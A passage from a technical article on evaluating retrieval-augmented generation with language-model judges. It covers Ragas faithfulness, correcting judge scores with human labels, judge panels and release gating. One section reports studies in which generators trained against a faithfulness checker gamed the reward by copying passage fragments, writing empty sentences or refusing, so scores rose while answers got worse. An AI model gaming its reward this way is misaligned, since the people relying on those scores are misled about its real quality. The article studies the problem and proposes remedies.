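A statement that information is missing can lower an answer's Ragas faithfulness score as well as its relevancy score. Mohammadi labelled 20 responses by hand and found five free of unsupported claims. Ragas scored all 20 below 1. It counted advice, arithmetic on supplied figures and "I don't have that information" as unsupported. If any score below 1 counts as a failure, Ragas fails every response and so matches the hand labels only on the 15 that contained unsupported claims. No other pass mark separated those 15 from the other five.

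A shop's assistant writes, "Sale items can't be refunded. You can exchange them. I couldn't find anything about delivery to Norway." If Ragas treats the last sentence as an unsupported claim, the reply scores 2/3. Deleting that sentence raises the score to 1.0, but the reply no longer tells the customer that the assistant found nothing about delivery to Norway.

Mohammadi doesn't consider this a fault in Ragas, which is meant to measure whether a response stays within its context. That seems generous, since "I couldn't find anything" adds no fact that the context could support. A developer can write the extraction prompt to skip statements about what the assistant knows, and use a separate judge to check whether the information is really missing.

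Mohammadi's own judge gave each part of the question a separate verdict. The table shows the percentage of parts that each model handled correctly, either by answering from the material alone or by making no claim about a part the material didn't cover. Both columns cover the same responses, which the models wrote without the added instruction.

| Model answering | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge |
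|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 32% |

With Haiku as judge, Haiku's answers scored ten points better than Llama's (95% interval 1 to 19). With Sonnet as judge, the difference was −2 points (−11 to +8), which is too uncertain to tell which model was better. Sonnet was stricter with both models, especially Haiku. Haiku may have favoured its own writing, but the two models also write differently, and the data can't separate these explanations.

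A larger effect remained when the judge changed. With Sonnet as the judge, the added instruction cut Haiku's rate of unsupported claims about uncovered parts from 85% to 2%, and Llama's from 93% to 9%.

Many of the remaining disputes between Mohammadi and the judges were over answers that made the material sound more definite than it was. One response turned "many job sites prohibit bots" into "No". Mohammadi reread these answers and found mistakes in both the hand labels and the judges' verdicts. In the last round of checks, Haiku matched the hand labels on 20 of 30 parts and Sonnet on 22. The pilot can't settle which judge was more accurate because it had only one labeller, who also wrote the rubric.

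### Bad retrieval or a faulty metric

A low faithfulness score, like a low relevancy score, can be caused by the retriever as well as the generator. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), tested this on 500 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. GPT-4o and the weaker Llama 3 8B answered them with normal retrieval, and again after Guo replaced the top document. The table shows the average Ragas faithfulness scores.

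| Retrieval | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Top document replaced | 0.71 | 0.59 |

Guo reports that worse retrieval lowered GPT-4o's Ragas faithfulness score by 17 points, or 19.3%. With normal retrieval, the weaker generator scored 14 points, or 15.9%, lower than GPT-4o. (Guo's text sometimes describes the two percentages as points.) Guo argues that a metric designed to assess generation should respond mainly to the generator, and concludes that Ragas faithfulness does not.

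The averages don't establish that. If the top document no longer contains the answer and GPT-4o fills the gap from memory, its answer is less faithful, and a perfect judge would lower the score too. The models in Mohammadi's pilot filled most gaps this way unless prompted not to. Kumar and colleagues also found that bad context changes what models write. Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 32% and 45% of 500 questions correctly with no context, but only 20% each with irrelevant context.

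Most of the fall seems more likely to reflect a real change in faithfulness, but part of it could be an error in the metric. GPT-4o may sometimes have replied that the documents didn't contain the answer, and Ragas may have marked that reply as unsupported. Testing this would require people to label the faithfulness of answers from both retrieval conditions. If their scores also fell by about 17 points, Ragas would be measuring a real change.

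Guo is right that the score doesn't show which component to fix. If a score were simply retrieval quality times generation quality, 0.9 × 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.9 would both give 0.72. Guo proves more generally that no single continuous score can identify the quality of two or more stages. A second score solves the problem here. The context-relevance score from ARES, another evaluation toolkit, fell from 0.92 to 0.59 with worse retrieval, but only to 0.89 with the weaker generator.

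A combined score can lead developers to the wrong component. Guo gave practitioners reports on a system with two planted faults (outdated documents and unfaithful answers). Of the 11 people who received combined, Ragas-style scores, 3 found both faults, compared with 9 of the 11 who received a separate score for each stage and 4 of the 10 who received no scores. The groups are too small to show that the combined scores were worse than no scores, but the combined scores weren't much help.

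Another of Guo's tests gives stronger evidence of a weakness. With a pass mark of 0.7, Ragas flagged only 36.8% of 400 answers that experts had confirmed as unfaithful. The pass mark explains some of the misses, since an answer with one unsupported claim in four scores 0.75 and passes even when Ragas catches the error. In another 29% of the misses, the answer stressed some retrieved facts at the expense of others. Such an answer can mislead even if every claim is supported, so checking claims one at a time won't reveal the problem.

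### Low faithfulness from strong models

An answer can also be good without being faithful. LongEval 2026, an evaluation of RAG on scientific papers, gave participants ten documents for each question, some of them irrelevant. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026) describes entries from two systems built on the open model Gemma 4 31B, and from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One Gemma system also filtered out weak passages and removed citations that didn't support the text.

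The table compares their own Ragas scores with two official measures, which the organisers calculated from hidden reference answers. Nugget coverage is the share of the expected information that an answer contains.

| System | Ragas faithfulness | Ragas relevancy | ROUGE | Nugget coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.741 | 0.531 | 0.132 | 0.210 |
| Gemma with filtering | 0.784 | 0.476 | 0.126 | 0.152 |
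| GPT-5.5 | 0.559 | 0.756 | 0.188 | 0.308 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.553 | 0.646 | 0.169 | 0.443 |

The two frontier models rank last on Ragas faithfulness but first on the official measures. Michaels and Johnson conclude that these models found the right documents but answered mostly from memory. For GPT-5.5, they base this partly on reading its outputs by hand. GPT-5.5's faithfulness score fell further, to 0.417, when the judge checked each answer against only the documents that answer cited, so the ten documents probably supported some claims that had the wrong citation.

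If that account is right, both rankings can be accurate. A model that knows the field may write an answer close to the reference without taking it from the supplied papers. A scientist who wants to check the answer against its citations will still have trouble doing so, and the faithfulness score reflects this.

Memory may not explain the whole gap. The frontier models read the full text of all ten papers, while the Gemma systems worked from selected chunks. An answer that combines points from several papers is harder to verify, and the judge may have missed some of the supporting text. Michaels and Johnson used one judge on 47 questions and did not calibrate it against human labels.

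The filtered system declined to reply when its passages lacked the answer, which lowered its relevancy score and its official results. It had the highest faithfulness score, but it wasn't significantly better than the plain Gemma system in citation faithfulness or relevancy.

### Revising and training towards a judge

Misleading scores do more damage when a system acts on them. Kumar and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer HaluEval questions and then revise its answers in response to a judge's comments. When Gemini saw the question but not the supporting text, its comments lowered the share of correct answers from 77% to 73%. Asking Llama to revise without comments gave 74%, so the revision itself may have caused much of the drop. When the judges saw the supporting text, Claude Haiku 4.5's comments raised accuracy by 15.7 points, while Gemini's made no clear difference.

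Training gives a generator many more chances to exploit a judge's weaknesses. A common method, GRPO, has the generator write several answers to the same question, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely in future, so the generator learns to copy passages if copying earns a high score.

In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained RAG generators with GRPO and a related method, using word-overlap measures, which take little compute, in place of the criteria that judges score. Some of the models learned to copy long stretches of the context. Ragas returned no faithfulness score for 28% to 41% of the answers from models that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the base model's answers to the same questions. If 41% of the scores are missing and the rest average 0.95, the true average could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.97.

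The copying models were also less accurate. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, the models trained with the standard setup averaged 0.21, compared with 0.51 for the base model. Nagori counted only answers that a model stated itself, so a copied passage scored zero even if it contained the right conclusion. Much of the loss therefore came from models that copied text instead of answering. When a model answered before copying, its response still contained the answer, followed by unnecessary text.

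A penalty for bad formatting, added to prevent gaming, instead raised the copy rate to 0.99, compared with 0.27 for models trained with text cleaning alone. Nagori trained on word overlap rather than on a judge's scores, so the results don't show exactly what would happen with Ragas as the training target.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, come closer to that case. They trained generators on the share of an answer's sentences that MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version accepts as supported. Let $\rho$ be the share of sentences copied from the passages, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ the shares of copied and self-written sentences that the checker accepts. The reward is

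$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

Copied sentences are nearly always supported, more often than sentences the model writes itself, so the reward rises with the share of copied sentences. On RAGTruth, human annotators found 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of self-written ones unsupported. At those rates, raising the copied share from 20% to 80% lifts the reward from 0.90 to 0.96, although the self-written sentences are no more reliable.

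The next table shows how training Qwen3.5-9B changed its results on a set of questions that need long answers. The last column is the share of expected short answers that appear in the text.

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Average words | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO, kept close to the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
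| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Plain GRPO came close to a perfect reward by copying short fragments. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour limited copying, but the model refused more than twice as often. Penalising copying led the model to refuse most questions and write empty sentences such as "The song was released". A developer who watched only the faithfulness score would have seen an improvement in every case.

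### Crediting only the model's own sentences

The remedy that Pham and colleagues propose, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- Less than half of its words fall in runs of five or more words copied from the passages.
- The checker doesn't accept it on the basis of the question alone, which rules out empty sentences.
- The checker gives it a probability $p$ above 0.5 of being supported by the passages.

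The credit for a sentence that passes is

$$1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

so a sentence with a probability of 0.9 earns 0.85, and one with 0.6 earns 0.26. All other sentences earn 0.

During training, the new method also compares each sentence with every other sentence that the model wrote for that question, and it always ranks copied, empty or unsupported sentences last. Ordinary GRPO reinforces or discourages a whole answer at once, so a copied sentence is rewarded when the sentences around it are good. In samples from the untrained models, GRPO would have reinforced 72.0% of copied sentences and 75.5% of well-supported, self-written ones, excluding sentences it would have left unchanged.

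Pham and colleagues compared the original and trained versions of four models on five sets of questions. Training reduced the unsupported share of sentences the models wrote themselves, rather than copied, by a median of 38%, according to a judge that played no part in the training. It raised the number of supported, self-written sentences per answer by 46%. In all 20 combinations of model and question set, the trained model copied less, refused less often and wrote fewer empty sentences than the original.

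Human annotators found 24.8% of the sentences in one model's answers unsupported, down from 33.2% before training. In 75 paired comparisons, they preferred the trained model's answer 22 times and the original model's 12 times, and rated the other 41 as ties.

Averaged over the 20 combinations, the ordinary faithfulness score was lower for the new method (90.6) than for GRPO kept close to the original model (92.7). But two judges that compared whole answers chose the new method's answer about 56% of the time, and human annotators preferred it in 28 pairs and the other answer in 14.

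The method's copy test only matches words, so it counts a close paraphrase as self-written. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones. The trained models also refused to answer less often when the passages didn't contain the answer, and on those questions the judge preferred the original model's refusals. A shop's assistant trained this way might be more likely to guess whether the shop delivers to Norway when the passages don't say.

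Copying isn't always a fault. If a customer wants the exact terms for returning sale shoes, the best reply may be to quote the policy word for word, but that reply would earn no credit.

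## Checking and correcting judge scores with human labels

To find out whether a judge works on a particular application, a developer has to compare its verdicts with those of people who have read the same answers and passages. The developer can also use these human labels to correct the judge's totals. Both uses depend heavily on which answers the developer picks for labelling, and a few hundred labels leave more uncertainty than most dashboards show.

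### Drawing and labelling the sample

Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* lists production logs, hand-written cases and model-generated cases as sources of test examples. Once an application has users, logs are the best source, because invented errors are often easier to detect than natural ones. The developer should draw answers at random from a few typical weeks and keep each with its question, the retrieved passages and any standing instructions the generator had.

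Two people then label every answer separately, without seeing the judge's verdict, and settle their differences afterwards. When there are three or more experts, Google's *Build an expert judge* uses the majority vote as the correct label. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for deciding whether a new version of a RAG application is fit for release. The system requires two annotators and treats their agreement as the upper limit for the judge, since raters make mistakes too.

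They also ask for at least 30 labelled answers for a rough check, and at least 100 before a judge's scores can influence a release. Even 100 answers may include too few unfaithful ones to measure the judge's catch rate precisely. Suppose the shoe shop tests its judge on 150 random answers, of which 15 are unfaithful. The judge catches 12 of the 15 and wrongly flags 14 of the other 135. Its catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 96%. Its false-alarm rate is 10%, with a narrower interval of 6% to 17%.

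Zeloni and colleagues therefore want the rarer label to make up at least 30% of the test set, which a random draw seldom provides. The shop needs some extra unfaithful answers, and customer complaints or staff corrections are safer sources than answers the judge has flagged. The judge has by definition caught all the flagged ones, so adding them would push its measured catch rate towards 100%. The shop should keep the extra answers apart from the random ones, because the extra ones can't be used to estimate how common errors are.

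### Tuning on one part and testing on the other

A developer who rewrites the judge's prompt until its scores match the human labels can no longer use those labels to measure the judge's accuracy. Developers usually avoid this by tuning the prompt on one part of the labeled sample and testing it once on the rest.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* for judges that scored from 1 to 5 how faithfully a generated text reported a short list of facts. They labelled 540 outputs and used them to improve the prompt, with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge. They then ran the finished prompt with several judges on those 540 outputs and on another 108 not used for tuning. The table gives weighted kappa with the human labels.

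| Judge | Tuning sample | Held-out sample |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

Kimi K3's kappa stayed at 0.71, while DeepSeek's fell from 0.56 to 0.35. Kochelka and colleagues suspect overfitting, which makes sense because they had fitted the prompt to DeepSeek's mistakes on those 540 outputs. Chance may also have contributed, since DeepSeek's exact-match rate fell only from 54.8% to 48.1%, a drop too small to distinguish reliably from zero with 108 items.

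The choice of judge affected the study's main result. The study included deliberately false facts to test whether models write less faithfully when the data contradict what they learned in training. The false facts lowered faithfulness by 0.05 points according to Kimi's scores and by 0.18 according to DeepSeek's. Kochelka and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's overall agreement would not have revealed this. RAG developers should check agreement separately on the groups they want to compare, such as old and new versions or short and long answers.

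A validation result also doesn't carry over from one subject to another. Zeloni and colleagues ran two judges on 1,200 answers from RAGBench, a collection of RAG answers from 12 datasets. Its reference labels come from language models calibrated against people. GPT-4o had an overall AUROC of 0.783 for detecting unfaithful answers, but this ranged from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on a set of expert questions. GPT-4.1 nano scored only 0.603 overall, where guessing gives 0.5. It still always returned a valid score with a plausible explanation, so a developer would have had no reason to doubt it from its output. Zeloni and colleagues repeat the validation for every client and whenever the judge model changes.

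### From a flag rate to a true rate

Once the developer knows both error rates, simple algebra can correct the judge's total. Solving the earlier formula for the flag rate, $y = \text{TPR} \cdot x + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - x)$, for the true share of unfaithful answers $x$ gives

$$x = \frac{y - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose the shop's judge flags 80% of unfaithful answers (TPR) and 10% of faithful ones (FPR), and the dashboard shows that it flagged 17% of last month's answers. The true rate is then

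$$x = \frac{0.17 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 0.10$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and shows that the raw figure can be too high or too low. With the shop's error rates, the judge reports too many unfaithful answers when the true rate is below one third, and too few when it is above.

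The correction fixes the total but doesn't identify which flags are wrong, and most flags are wrong when errors are rare. The table shows the results the same judge would give on 10,000 answers at two true error rates.

| | True rate 10% | True rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful answers flagged | 800 of 1,000 | 80 of 100 |
| Faithful answers flagged | 900 of 9,000 | 990 of 9,900 |
| Flag rate on the dashboard | 17% | 10.7% |
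| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 7% |

If the shop cut its errors by 90%, the score on the dashboard would fall by only about six points, and staff reviewing flagged answers would find about 93% of them fine. They would probably conclude that the judge had broken, although its error rates hadn't changed.

### The margin of error

The developer only has estimates of TPR and FPR, and dividing by their difference magnifies any error in them. With $n$ judged answers, and $m_u$ unfaithful and $m_f$ faithful ones among the human labels, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

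$$\frac{1}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}} \sqrt{\frac{y(1-y)}{n} + x^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_u} + (1-x)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_f}}$$

Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for limited samples. In their simulations, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals calculated from raw judge scores almost never contained it, because they were narrow and centred on the wrong value.

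If the shop has 10,000 judged answers and 200 random human labels, 20 of them for unfaithful answers, its estimate is 10% give or take 6.3 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 200 labels, so judging another 100,000 answers would hardly help. The false-alarm rate contributes the most uncertainty because it applies to the nine in ten answers that are faithful. Splitting the 200 labels evenly between faithful and unfaithful answers would widen the margin to 7.7 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind as a pilot to decide how many more of each to label.

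The shop could also ignore the judge and report the share of unfaithful answers among its 200 random labels. The margin would be 4.2 points, narrower than the corrected judge's. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth using. If it is equally accurate on good and bad answers, it must be right at least 85% of the time when half the answers are bad, and by the same formula about 93% of the time when a tenth are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was on another benchmark.

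The correction is useful mainly because a developer can reuse it. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the developer can label, say, 200 answers once and correct every later month's figure without new labels.

### Prediction-powered inference and ARES

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of a small random sample. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge to check whether the labelled answers happened to be better or worse than the rest. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the later version, called PPI++, as

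$$\hat{x} = \bar{h} + \lambda\,(\bar{y}_{\text{all}} - \bar{y}_{\text{lab}})$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the rate according to people on the labelled answers, $\bar{y}_{\text{lab}}$ is the judge's flag rate on those same answers, and $\bar{y}_{\text{all}}$ is its flag rate on the large unlabelled set. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 in the original method. PPI++ chooses the value that gives the narrowest margin, and a poor judge gets a weight near 0.

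Suppose people find 12% of the shop's 200 labelled answers unfaithful. The judge flags 19% of those 200 but 17% of all 10,000, so the labelled sample probably has a slightly higher share of unfaithful answers than the full set. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is $12 + (17 - 19) = 10\%$. For this judge, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.45, which gives 11.1%.

The table compares the margins for the shop's judge at a true rate of 10%, always with 200 random labels and 10,000 judged answers.

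| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| Correction with the two error rates | ±6.3 points |
| Original prediction-powered inference | ±4.6 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.5 points |

Adding the judge's scores through PPI++ improves the estimate about as much as 90 extra human labels would. This is useful, but even 10,000 judge scores don't replace human labels. With many judge scores, the variance is multiplied by $1 - \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In this example $\rho^2$ is 0.31, even though the judge is right on 89% of answers.

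In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) gives rules of thumb for this figure. A judge is worth including when $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. Arawjo's free software, evalstats, makes these corrections automatically but needs at least 15 human labels to report a result. Even 200 labels can leave much uncertain, as the shop's margins show.

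Choosing more carefully which answers to label can help as much as using a better formula. If the shop labels 100 random flagged answers and 100 random accepted ones, it might find that 47% of the flagged answers and 2.4% of the accepted ones are unfaithful. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives an overall rate of $0.17 \times 47\% + 0.83 \times 2.4\% = 10\%$, with a margin of roughly 3 points.

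*ARES* (2023) applied prediction-powered inference to RAG in the year the method appeared. According to Zeloni and colleagues, ARES trains small judges on synthetic data, then calibrates them using this method and a small set of human labels. Ragas, also from 2023, reports the judge's score without correction. Developers who have human scores on the same scale can correct Ragas scores, or any other numerical judge output, in the same way.

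### When the labelled sample differs from live traffic

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the traffic. Suppose the shop instead uses its special test set, in which half of the answers are unfaithful. People reject 50% of the test answers and the judge flags 45%. The original method would add the five-point difference to the live flag rate of 17% and report 22%, when the true rate is 10%. The correction based on error rates would still give 10%, because it needs only TPR and FPR, which don't depend on the proportion of unfaithful answers. Lee and colleagues confirmed this difference in simulations and prefer the older error-rate correction for that reason, despite its wider margins of error.

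That correction itself assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on live answers as on labelled ones. If the judge catches 80% of the errors in the test set but only 50% of the subtler errors in live answers, the flag rate will be 14%, and the formula will give an error rate of 5.7% when the true rate is 10%. New products, a different retriever or customers writing in another language could all cause such a gap. Labelling a few dozen recent answers each month would at least reveal a large gap.

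Comparisons between generators are the least reliable, because a judge may be better at spotting one generator's errors than another's. For example, suppose two assistants are both unfaithful in 10% of their answers, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of the faithful answers from each. If it catches 80% of the first assistant's errors and 60% of the second's, it flags 17% of the first assistant's answers and 15% of the second's. With 10,000 answers from each, this difference would be highly significant in a standard test. Correcting both figures with the judge's error rates on the first assistant widens the gap, giving 10% and 7.1%.

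Fiedler found a real case of this with questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with known answers. Mistral Large judged answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
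| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting the scores with the same error rates for both models made the wrong conclusion far stronger. PPI++ put the right model ahead but estimated its lead at three times the true size. In mathematics, the judge seemed to perform similarly on both models' answers, but the shared correction still produced a false difference between them.

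Fiedler advises labelling each model's answers separately, publishing the judge's error rates for each model, and making a weaker claim when those rates are high. This doubles the labelling, but the results in the table give little reason to trust methods that need less of it.

Judge scores still need correcting with human labels when agreement is high. Arawjo found that for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, tests on raw judge scores were most likely to report a false difference when agreement was "almost perfect". Presumably this is because a judge's remaining bias stands out more when its scores contain little random noise. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, careful researchers use several judges, two human raters and a held-out validation set, but still get a highly significant false result.

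### Panels and repeated votes

Another way to improve judging is to use several judges. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports on guidance for auditing judges that Google issued in October 2026. Google recommends scoring the same output repeatedly to measure stability and comparing the judge with experts on a chance-corrected measure such as kappa. It also recommends using several judges, each scoring one criterion, with at least two different models scoring the same output. Google suggests that agreement between models can help teams notice a deteriorating evaluation without immediate human review.

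How much agreement is worth depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on entailment, the task closest to faithfulness checking. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was $r = 0.391$. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth:

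$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

However many similar judges one adds, this can't exceed $1/r$, or about 2.6.

| Dataset | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, nine judges as good as those in the panel but with independent errors would have reached about 94% accuracy. When all nine judges in the panel gave the same label, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never have agreed on a wrong label. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

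Kohli chose many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings, and the result might be less severe on clear-cut claims. The panel also did better than its average member, which scored 67.5% on MNLI, and a developer can't know which judge is best without labels. A small panel is therefore a sensible choice for someone who has no labels yet, but someone with a few hundred is probably better off using them to pick one good judge.

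Asking the same judge repeatedly adds even less independent information, but it can reduce false alarms if an answer is flagged only when every run flags it. Suppose the shop's judge always flags 4% of faithful answers and flags another 12% half of the time. One run wrongly flags $4 + 6 = 10\%$ of faithful answers. Requiring three runs to agree lowers this to $4 + 12/8 = 5.5\%$, and adding more runs can't lower it below 4%. However, this rule also misses more errors. If each unfaithful answer has an 80% chance of being flagged on each run, independently, all three runs will flag only $0.8^3$, or 51%, of unfaithful answers.

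### Fewer false alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool, whose AI tools millions of teachers use, adopted the unanimous rule after false alarms overwhelmed its analysts. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 evaluators, each of which looks for one fault, such as a factual error, excessive praise or an ungrounded claim. Analysts use the flags to decide whether to change the product, and the flags don't block anything a student sees. Over six months the evaluators had flagged about 140,000 outputs, and a second model failed to confirm 94% of those flags. One day, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% because the vendor had upgraded the judge model.

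The team made three changes:

- Most evaluators now run up to five times and raise a flag only if every run fails the output. The first pass ends the process, so the extra cost is small.
- Each evaluator uses whichever of three models suited it best.
- The rubrics reserve a fail for clear cases. The one for excessive praise used to fail any output with three praising phrases close together, and now treats that count as insufficient by itself.

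To check that the softer rubrics still caught serious faults, the team wrote 570 synthetic cases with glaring failures, between 12 and 79 per evaluator. It measured false alarms on 2,482 other synthetic cases.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 | 43 |
| Precision per flag | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Glaring failures caught, by evaluator | 73% to 100% | 100% |

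An analyst who used to find one real fault in about 170 flags now finds one in two. The direction of this change is more certain than the exact figures, because the team chose its settings on the same 2,482 cases that it reports, and it checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but the new ones entirely by hand. If the rules dismissed some genuine faults, the old precision was higher than 0.6%, but it would have been only about 1% even if the old evaluators had caught all 43 of the faults found later. The figures leave out another five evaluators, which checked whether outputs followed instructions and never reached an acceptable false-alarm rate.

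It is also unclear how many moderate faults the new system misses. The evaluator for ungrounded claims, the closest to a faithfulness judge, flagged 4.15% of the cases before the change and none after it. It still caught every glaring failure, but those cases were deliberately obvious, and a wrong deadline in an otherwise sound answer is harder to spot. Rohlfs and colleagues accept the risk of missed faults for a queue that guides product decisions, but say that the unanimous rule would be wrong for live moderation. A shop that blocks unfaithful answers before customers see them should be similarly cautious.

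### Deciding whether to release a new version

The system that Zeloni and colleagues built uses the judge's scores to assign each test case one of four outcomes: promote, manual review, block or not evaluable. A case with no results at all is not evaluable. If the judge returns text where a number should be, or a score well outside the allowed range, the system records a judge failure and sends the case to a person. It never replaces the invalid score with a zero, which would look like a terrible answer, or leaves the case out of the average.

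One blocked case blocks the release of the whole version. If any case needs review or lacks evidence, a person has to look at it before the release can go ahead. A judge's faithfulness scores can block a release only after the judge has passed validation on that client's own material. Until then, the scores can only be used to send cases to review.

The system estimates the probability, given the results so far, that a new version's pass rate is more than three percentage points below the old version's. It blocks the release if this probability reaches 0.8, and its stricter setting also flags the release for review if it reaches 0.4. Zeloni and colleagues used simulations to compare this method with a simple rule that promotes any version whose observed pass rate is no more than three points below the old one. The results below are for 200 test cases.

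| True change in pass rate | Simple rule promotes | Stricter setting promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Down 5 points | 29.3% | 22.2% |
| None | 82.1% | 76.2% |
| Up 5 points | 99.8% | 99.4% |

The improvement is modest. More than a fifth of the worse versions still get through, and with 50 cases more than a third do. A looser setting, which triggers a review only at 0.5 or above, let through about as many bad versions as the simple rule. The limiting factor is the number of cases. With 200 cases per version and a pass rate around 86%, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a true drop of five points is hard to detect by any method.

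Zeloni and colleagues treat the two versions' results as independent, even though both versions normally answer the same questions. They list a paired comparison as future work. Pairing would probably help, because some questions are hard for every version, and comparing answers question by question removes the effect of that shared difficulty. The shop could start by having people read only the questions that one version passed and the other failed.
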